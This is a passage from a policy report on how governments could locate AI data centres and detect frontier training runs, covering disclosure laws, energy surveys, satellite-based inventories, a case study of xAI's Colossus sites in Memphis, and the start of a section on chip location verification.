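Texas acted before FERC, with Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025. The law covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more and lets the state's utility commission set a lower threshold. An applicant must tell the utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It must also disclose its backup generators, show that it controls the site and pay at least $100,000 for the first study. In March 2026 ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, proposed adding a similar disclosure requirement to its procedure for studying requests in batches.

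These rules should make the Texas queue a better guide to which campuses are real, but a careful developer could exploit their limits. Developers have to disclose only rival sites in Texas, so a company can still seek power from a utility in Oklahoma without mentioning it. They also give their answers to the utility rather than the public, and only once, when they apply, which may be three years before the first chip arrives.

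### Surveys of existing data centers

The federal government has no direct count of how much electricity data centers use. Its standard estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies equipment shipments by the typical consumption of each device and adds simulated energy use for cooling. The report projects that data centers will use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. This method works for national planning but can't show where individual data centers are.

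On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, proposed a direct annual survey of every data center of one megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). It had tested questions earlier that year in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the survey would start that year as Form EIA-872. It would include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The same article reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to the annual form that utilities already complete.

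The EIA has reason to go slowly. In early 2024 it launched a compulsory emergency survey of bitcoin miners. A trade group and the mining company Riot sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

The European Union has collected data on individual data centers since 2024 under its Energy Efficiency Directive. The owner or operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. The report covers, among other things, the site's location, floor area, installed power, and electricity and water use. Sites used only for defence are exempt. About 770 data centers reported in the first round, around a third of those the European Commission thought the rule covered. The Commission publishes totals but keeps the entries for individual sites confidential.

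In China, developers need an energy review from government planners before they build a project that will use more than about five million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of less than 600 kilowatts.

These thresholds differ greatly. At Larkfield's ratio of chips to megawatts, 50 megawatts would run the equivalent of 75,000 H100s, which at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days.

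| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Time for that site to reach 10²⁶ operations | When the site reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | 26 days | Once, on applying |
| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW | 39 days | On applying, then continuously if telemetry is adopted |
| EIA survey (proposed) | 1 MW | About 5 years | Yearly |
| EU database | 0.5 MW of computing equipment | About a decade | Yearly |

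A site just under the FERC threshold could therefore finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks without counting as a large load. The survey thresholds are low enough to cover any site that could do such a run alone, but the survey data arrive late. A European operator reports its January consumption about 16 months later, in May of the following year.

### Who could put the records together

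These records can be matched by location. Larkfield's deed, diesel permit and service agreement might name three different companies, but they all concern the same parcel of land. An office with access to the county, state and utility files could match the records for the few hundred largest sites, and keep the matches up to date, without a huge staff.

No federal body has the job of combining these records. FERC may soon hold contracts and, through the grid operators, live readings, and according to 商傳媒 it has approved a registry to which utilities will report customers of 50 megawatts or more. But its authority covers interstate transmission and wholesale power, and it stresses in its summary of the June orders that they leave retail electricity sales to the states. The Environmental Protection Agency links air and water permits at the same address in a national registry, but it has no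 interest in chips. The Energy Department has come closest to asking for a combined view. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department told FERC it would be useful to track continuously whether each project enters service, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled. The department's purpose was to charge the right customers for new power plants.

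The EIA would have the most complete list, but the law might not let a regulator use it. For most of its surveys, the agency must give company-level answers to other federal agencies that request them for official purposes. Some surveys fall under a statistical confidentiality law that bars any use except statistics, and officials who disclose the answers can be imprisoned. If Form EIA-872 falls under that law, the government could have a list of nearly every large data center in the country but be unable to use it to send inspectors.

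A state could act sooner than the federal government. Its utility commission can demand service agreements, its environmental agency already has the air permits, and its counties hold the deeds. Virginia or Texas could build a good register of its own data centers largely under existing powers, but the register would not cover any part of a training run that took place in another state.

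## Satellite images and public inventories of AI data centers

The owner of a campus like Larkfield can keep some of its paperwork private, but satellites can photograph the site. Private researchers, who have no power to demand documents, have used such images to compile lists of AI data centers. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed of these lists, which it launched in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. By late November 2026, the list covered 96 sites with computing equipment totaling 15.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

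### What is visible from above

From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Analysts tell the two apart by the equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three signs that together identify a modern AI data center:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands beside the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators form rows of plain boxes along the walls, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
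- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that a building of that size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Residents and campaigners could count the gas turbines in aerial photographs of Memphis because turbines have round exhaust stacks. An analyst needs images with pixels of about 50 centimetres to recognise most of this equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a chiller.

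The visible signs of an AI data center vary between companies and countries. Substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes a large area in a predictable order. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation's report uses this sequence to check the claims of Khazna, a company building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel looks nearly complete only in an image from August. The company originally promised to open the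 site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

Checking declarations this way has a long precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to assess what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

### From a tip to a number of chips

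Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a tip, such as a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Its analysts then looked through images of Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

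Once they have the location, the analysts estimate the site's power from its cooling. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the site's cooling capacity has to match the power its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document.

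The rest is arithmetic:

- Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies.
- Total site power = computing power × 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or × 1.4 for most others.
- Number of chips = computing power ÷ power per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network.

The last step requires knowing which chips are inside, which images don't show. Epoch AI sometimes learns this from the company. Otherwise, it guesses based on estimates of which chips the site's owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

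Suppose the chillers at Larkfield indicate 100 megawatts of computing equipment. An analyst who assumes the chips are H100s, which draw about 1.45 kilowatts each with overheads, will estimate that the campus has 69,000 and would take 42 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent utilisation. An analyst who assumes a newer chip, which draws 1.74 kilowatts and is two and a half times as fast, will estimate 57,000 chips, equivalent to 144,000 H100s, and a run of 20 days. The second analyst has the right chip, but the estimate is still a fifth below Larkfield's true capacity of 180,000 H100 equivalents because the campus's overheads are lower than the standard figure.

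Real sites differ just as much in how much computing capacity they get from each megawatt. New Carlisle has the most power of any site on Epoch AI's list but ranks third in computing capacity, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing capacity from each megawatt as Horinger does.

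The power estimates are fairly good. The cooling model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, although it had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error.

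Permits and company statements help to catch such errors. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, from sources including the substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and a report by the developer, Crusoe. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### How much the inventory misses

Epoch AI estimates that its list of data centers covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because both the capacity on the list and the world total are estimates. Epoch AI bases the world total on chip sales, which it reconstructs from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Coverage was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's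 *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44 percent in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The missing half includes some sites that could be found, because Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide a significant amount of computing. Some of those are probably too obscure to appear in any news story or database, so no tip would lead to them.

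Coverage also depends on the country. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites on the list in September were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI learns much about American sites from local permits, which are harder to get elsewhere. But the Horinger estimate shows that analysts can use images to roughly estimate a site's size even when its country offers little help. A government could use the same method if a domestic developer refused to answer questions.

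Commercial inventories are longer but less specific. The 451 Research database lists more than 13,000 data centers in 130 countries, according to Bordelon of Princeton University's library. The library receives updates twice a year. Most of those sites have nothing to do with frontier AI, but an official could use such a list to find addresses to check.

### Owners and addresses

Financial tracing accounts for far more AI chips than searches for data centers do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares two sets of Epoch AI data on the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to an owner, but as of November 2025 it had located the facilities holding only 15 percent.

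The gap exists because the owner data come from sales. Nvidia's accounts help to show roughly how many chips Microsoft bought, but not whether they went to Wisconsin, Georgia or another continent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, and it counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them almost entirely.

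This is still very useful to a government with power over those companies, because it could order all five to list the addresses of their sites and then compare the totals with what the companies bought. Without such an order, knowing the owner narrows the search only to that owner's sites, some of which may be unknown.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the owner data to put a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They start with the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a particular company, of which 1.12 million were in a general category for China. They expect that much of the rest could be traced with more work, which would leave around a million. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building, so the limit holds only if the known owners are not hiding anything themselves.

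The owner estimates are based largely on what companies tell investors. Nvidia said that its five biggest cloud and technology customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners divides that revenue among the five by combining analysts' estimates with the companies' reported capital spending. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during a year of rapid AI construction. Epoch AI thought that unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

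Leases can give an earlier warning. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Oracle leased more than two gigawatts of American data center capacity, more than any other company, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Oracle's capital spending then rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, according to its accounts. The company told investors that most of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, because it rents the buildings.

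Figures like these can be used to check estimates based on the images. If a company has bought far more chips than its known sites could power, it has other sites or uninstalled chips. If its sites appear to hold more chips than it bought, either analysts have misread the cooling equipment or some of the chips belong to someone else. The check fails when both datasets rely on the same source. For example, Epoch AI bases its estimate of the chips xAI owns on images and records of xAI's data centers, so that estimate can't be used to confirm what is inside them.

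Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running in a data center until months later. Sales records don't include smuggled chips, which Epoch AI also leaves out of its figures for China.

### Sites too small to recognise

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site analysts can still recognise. They assume about one kilowatt per H100, including cooling and other overheads. The last column of this table uses the same 40 percent utilisation as before.

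| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | About 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 80 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers that look like those of many other businesses. A data center with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

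The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. But only four sites were below 10 megawatts, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies or more persistent researchers may be able to find smaller sites.

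Recognising a data center in an image is also much easier than finding one in a whole country. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms, many times the number of large data centers. According to the Federation's report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding even very large sites from scratch.

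Small data centers far outnumber large ones. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centers above 100 megawatts, 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals, and Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. The estimates also predate most of the current construction boom. Still, a small team could examine every site above 10 megawatts by hand, though examining the rest would require a large organisation.

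The difficulty with small sites matters less for the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because a single small site would take so long to reach it. The difficulty matters more for the lower European threshold, for runs split among many small sites, and as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of an international agreement most likely to fail first. All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, for example by releasing its heat into a large body of water.

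### How old the picture is

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the images for free. Their ten-metre pixels show cleared land and new roofs but are far too coarse for counting fans. Sharper commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a customer can pay for a satellite to take a new one. Clouds can delay any of these images. Google Earth's free high-resolution images are often old. The Federation's series on Ajman has eight images over 18 months, with a gap of four and a half months between two of them.

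Someone also has to examine the images, which adds delay. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* dates its construction status for Horinger to 18 August 2026, and Epoch AI updated the site's main entry on 6 November. Such delays matter little for tracking construction, which takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), but they are too long for following a training run.

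Even a new image shows little about what a finished building is doing. Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was operating, partly because satellite imagery showed coloured smears on its cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different position in each colour. The smears are good evidence that the cooling was on when the satellite passed, but they don't show how many chips were working or whether the fans were still turning the next day.

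Infrared images record heat, so they are better suited to detecting activity. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed sites. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. According to the Federation's report, that should be sharp enough to show useful detail on buildings and equipment. Regular thermal images might show a hall starting up or cooling down but, like power meter readings, would not be enough to identify training.

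Pilz and Heim argued in late 2024 that analysts can't readily extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that they were too pessimistic about capacity, at least for large sites. They were right about present use. Epoch AI notes that the sites it tracks typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, and counting chillers would not reveal the difference. An owner can also replace all the chips without changing the outside of the building. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center and became an AI site in 2025, according to GlobeSt.

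It is just as hard to tell who uses a data center. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the site's chips, based on evidence that includes satellite images and regulatory filings. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks that entry "speculative".

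## What public records showed about xAI's Colossus in Memphis

Unlike at Google's Omaha site, where the user is a guess, there was never any doubt about who uses xAI's first building in Memphis, Tennessee, because reporters, lawyers and photographers in light aircraft have followed the project since 2024. Memphis is therefore a good place to test how much public records can reveal about a training run.

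Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis. Colossus 2 is a larger campus near the state line, powered by gas turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.

### The timeline

Many of the dates come from xAI's opponents. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed against xAI over the Southaven turbines, attaches emails between the company's consultants and Mississippi's environmental regulator. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group representing the NAACP, has published a chronology, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* use satellite images and company statements to date the growth of the two sites.

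| Event | When it happened | When and how the public learned | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI subsidiary leases the first building | 22 March 2024 | 5 June 2024, press conference | 75 days |
| Gas turbines arrive there | Summer 2024 | 10 August 2024, newspaper report | Up to two months |
| First 100,000 chips running | 2 September 2024 | 22 July 2024, post by Elon Musk | Claimed six weeks early |
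| Land clearing for Colossus 2 | By 28 February 2025 | 7 March 2025, announcement | About a week |
| Turbines at Colossus 1 reach 35 | By 31 March 2025 | 9 April 2025, aerial photographs | At least nine days |
| xAI subsidiary buys the Southaven site | 16 July 2025 | Early August 2025, newspaper report | About three weeks |
| First turbines reach Southaven | 1 August 2025 | November 2025, neighbours complain of noise | About three months |
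| First cluster at Colossus 2 running | About 19 October 2025 | 20 May 2026, share prospectus gives chips and power | Seven months |
| Anthropic starts using Colossus 1 | About 1 June 2026 | 6 May 2026, announcement | Announced about four weeks early |

Musk's posts appeared quickly but were unreliable. In July 2024 he wrote that training had begun in Memphis on 100,000 H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that the site had only 25,000 three weeks later. In January 2026 he called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, according to Teslarati. SpaceX later reported in its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, that its whole AI business had 0.8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 accounted for more than 0.3 gigawatts of that, which left less than 0.5 for Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 239 megawatts that January. An official who believed Musk's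 January post would have overestimated Colossus 2's capacity by a factor of two to four.

Electricity records usually come years before a data center opens, but in Memphis they came too late to warn of the new cluster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis's city utility, approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024, two months after all 100,000 chips were running. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) had reported in August that the load might soon move to the grid. xAI relied heavily on turbines until the new supply was ready. At Colossus 2, too, the grid couldn't deliver enough power on the company's schedule, according to Scientific American.

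Some officials knew about xAI's projects much earlier than the public did. SELC says local officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before the Memphis project was announced in June 2024. In Mississippi, the buyer of the Southaven site was MZX Tech LLC, a name most people reading the deed would not have connected with xAI. But nine days after the purchase, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, wrote to the state regulator about the company's plans for turbines there. By 18 August, xAI's consultants had confirmed to the regulator that three turbines were on site, and they sent further updates until December.

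The regulator therefore learned about the first turbines within 17 days, three months before the neighbours learned of them from the noise. 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* relays an August 2025 report by The Daily Memphian, which had used Mississippi's public records law to get the company's air pollution modelling. That report revealed the plan, but not when the turbines started. A government that could read its own agencies' correspondence would have had much more current information than the table suggests. However, the correspondence was about nitrogen oxides, and an air quality office had no reason to pass it to anyone interested in AI.

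### Permitted turbines and actual turbines

Colossus 1 had no air permit when it opened. On 1 August 2024, after residents reported turbines, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and the department found none.

Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit (Fortune, 2025). Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at SELC, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. xAI said it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously and that its temporary turbines complied with the law.

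xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines. That April, SELC and SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, photographed 35. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running. A second flight on 24 April carried a thermal camera, and its images showed more than 30 in operation.

The department issued the permit on 2 July 2025 and said that xAI had met all the applicable rules, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI said its emissions controls would make the site the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country", in a statement quoted by WREG, a local television station. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the business association that had announced the project, described the 15 turbines as secondary emergency backup. It had also said that some of the temporary turbines would be removed now that the site had reached "full operational capacity", the Memphis Flyer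 reported. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reported that images still showed 24 turbines when the permit was issued. In its chronology, SELC credits its own threat of a lawsuit for the removal of the unpermitted turbines.

Before building in Southaven, xAI asked the Mississippi regulator whether its turbines would need a permit. The regulator replied on 29 July 2025 that they would not, because they would stay on trailers and leave within twelve months. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in a revised rule that even portable turbines need permits. The NAACP sued in April, and xAI argued that it had relied on what the state told it.

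On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, she found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that the court didn't have to follow that position. She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or shut the turbines down.

For someone trying to measure the sites, the legal question matters less than the mismatch between the permits and the photographs.

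| Place and date | Turbines with a permit | Turbines visible | Turbines running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, April 2025 | 0 | 35 | More than 30 |
| Colossus 1, early July 2025 | 15 | 24 | Unknown |
| Southaven, 31 October 2025 | 0 | 18 | At least 9 |
| Southaven, 7 April 2026 | 41, all of other models | At least 27 | Unknown |

Permit records first understated the generating capacity at xAI's sites, then overstated it. For months they showed none at sites with hundreds of megawatts. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a 41-turbine, 1,200-megawatt plant at Southaven. According to the complaint, that permit covered none of the 27 turbines already there, which could produce 495 megawatts. An official relying on the permit alone would then have estimated more than twice the capacity actually installed.

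Thermal images did better, because they showed which turbines were hot. On 31 October 2025, SELC's partners used them to find nine turbines running at Southaven, five small and four large. Based on the capacities in the complaint, those nine could have produced at most about 165 megawatts. Epoch AI believes that Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of computing equipment by then, not counting cooling. A single flight can't show whether the grid or the site's batteries supplied the rest, the camera missed some turbines, or many chips were idle.

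The lawsuit also brought out information that no permit would contain. In June 2026, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. According to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and revealed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had been used to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. One part of the federal government evidently knew a good deal about how xAI's models were being used, and disclosed it to keep the turbines running. The court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and Judge Brown ruled against xAI eleven days later.

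### New tenants in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, it was easy to identify the tenant of Colossus, because xAI owned the chips and used them for Grok. That changed within about two months.

In April, SpaceX agreed to provide computing to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. The prospectus, published two weeks later, showed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in both buildings, and that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. On 5 June, SpaceX signed another agreement, with Google, for $920 million a month from October.

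All of this became public because the companies announced it or securities law required disclosure. Epoch AI saw no major changes at Colossus 1 between February and mid-June 2026, even though the site's user changed from xAI to Anthropic, a competitor, during that period. To date the handover, Epoch AI had to assume that Anthropic received the chips at the announced time.

The disclosures are also vague about who has which chips. The Daily Memphian's *Anthropic paying $15B a year to rent Memphis data center from SpaceX* treated the whole payment as rent for Colossus 1, although the prospectus says the payment covers capacity in both buildings. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements cover about 325,000 chips. Subtracting the chips in Colossus 1 leaves roughly 100,000 in Colossus 2.

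robonomics, in *SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis, puts Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 at about 95,000 chips and Google's at 110,000, which together would be around 40 percent of the campus. But the agreement with Google, as quoted there, refers only to "access to compute capacity". Epoch AI's entry for Colossus 2, updated in August, lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users, but not Google. SpaceX has since acquired Cursor, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, notes, so one of those tenants now belongs to the landlord.

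Now that SpaceX is a listed company, it has to report every quarter. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the three months to 30 September, and the company announced those results on 20 October. If a tenant moved in unannounced at the start of July, the first hint could be a change in revenue reported more than three months later.

### What an official could have known on three dates

This section describes what an official could have learned on three dates from all the public records then available, without the power to ask xAI questions. On each date, xAI was working on a different model.

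| | 1 December 2024 | 24 April 2025 | 20 May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model in training | Grok 3 | Grok 4, very probably | Grok 5 |
| Could the official name the site? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its capacity? | Roughly | Roughly | Yes, for both buildings together |
| Its tenant? | xAI | xAI | Several, but not who had which chips |
| Was a run in progress? | A good guess | A guess, probably with the wrong name | Yes, because the company said so |

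By December 2024, the official would have known about TVA's approval for 150 megawatts, press reports of turbines and Musk's claim of 100,000 H100s. These agree well with Epoch AI's later figure of 139 megawatts of computing equipment. A cluster that size can perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Because xAI had announced the site as a place to train Grok and had few customers to serve, the official could also have inferred that most of the chips were probably being used for training. That inference would have been right, since Musk said in early January that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model on 17 February 2025. But no permit or photograph showed that this run was underway, and the inference only worked because xAI was a young company with one large cluster.

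The evidence about power was much better by 24 April 2025, the day of the thermal flight over Colossus 1. More than 30 turbines were running, and at the average size of the 35 on site, 30 of them could produce about 360 megawatts. But it was harder to tell what the site was computing. Grok 3 was now answering users' questions, so a busy site was weaker evidence of training. Musk was also promising a model called Grok 3.5 that spring, but xAI never released it and released Grok 4 in July instead. xAI has not published the date when work on Grok 4 began, and that date depends partly on how a training run is defined. If Grok 4 inherited Grok 3's parameters, its run had been underway since 2024.

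By 20 May 2026, the official would not have needed to guess, because the prospectus published that day said that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". The passage attracted notice the same day, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his blog (Willison (2026)). It is much stronger evidence than a post by Musk, because a company and its directors can be liable for false statements in a prospectus. It gave the official four of the five facts about a run, along with the name of the model.

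Even this statement gave no start date, number of chips or expected end. According to 凤凰网, Musk had posted on 8 April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. All seven would have shared the same power supply and cooling, so neither a meter nor a satellite could have told them apart. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that the prospectus also said the next expansion of Colossus 2 "is designed to train" Grok 5. Both statements could be true if the run was due to move onto more chips, or if it was at a small early stage in May, with most of the training still to come.

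The information then went out of date. SpaceXAI released another model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The release showed that some training run had ended, but by then it was too late to stop that run. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December. In August, Musk said the company planned to train it on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, and in December he said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the training software. The May 2026 run may have continued throughout, or the company may have abandoned it and started again from new parameters. An official in December could not have known which had happened, and an order to stop "the Grok 5 run" might have referred to a run that no longer existed.

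### How typical Memphis is

xAI built very quickly, and the effect on the records was mixed. It had the first cluster running in 122 days, according to the prospectus, whereas a large campus usually takes around two years. This left little time for filings to give a warning. On the other hand, speed is the reason it needed the turbines, and turbines are loud, hot and easy to photograph. A campus that waits for a grid connection produces a longer paper trail and much less for a thermal camera to see.

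The conflict also produced evidence. Residents noticed the turbines, SELC paid attention to them for two years, and a lawsuit made the regulator's emails public. A government can't count on similar scrutiny of every data center. Larkfield's neighbours might welcome the tax revenue, and if Larkfield ran on grid power, there would be no turbines to sue over.

Musk's publicity is even less typical, since most developers don't post how many models they are training at a named site. The prospectus named Grok 5 because SpaceX was asking investors to pay for its AI division, which reported an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026. An unlisted company would not have had to publish a prospectus, and a listed one with many data centers could describe its computing capacity without saying which model it was training where.

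Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, drew far less attention than Colossus 1 in the same period, although it was much larger. Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centers ranks Papillion first on 11 August 2024, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, compared with about 25,000 at Colossus 1. The Daily Memphian had just reported on xAI's missing permits.

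## Chip location verification

Analysts of the Memphis sites had to infer the number of chips from cooling equipment, permits and company statements. A government could also get information from the chips themselves. Nvidia's recent AI chips contain a secret key for signing messages, and the time a signed reply takes to reach a server limits how far away the chip can be. The leading proposals for tracking AI chips use this method, called delay-based location verification, mainly to detect exported chips that smugglers divert to China.

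### How the check works

The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip, but can't produce one. A check then takes three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
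3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signature identifies the chip. Because nobody could have predicted the number, the chip must have signed it after the clock started. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

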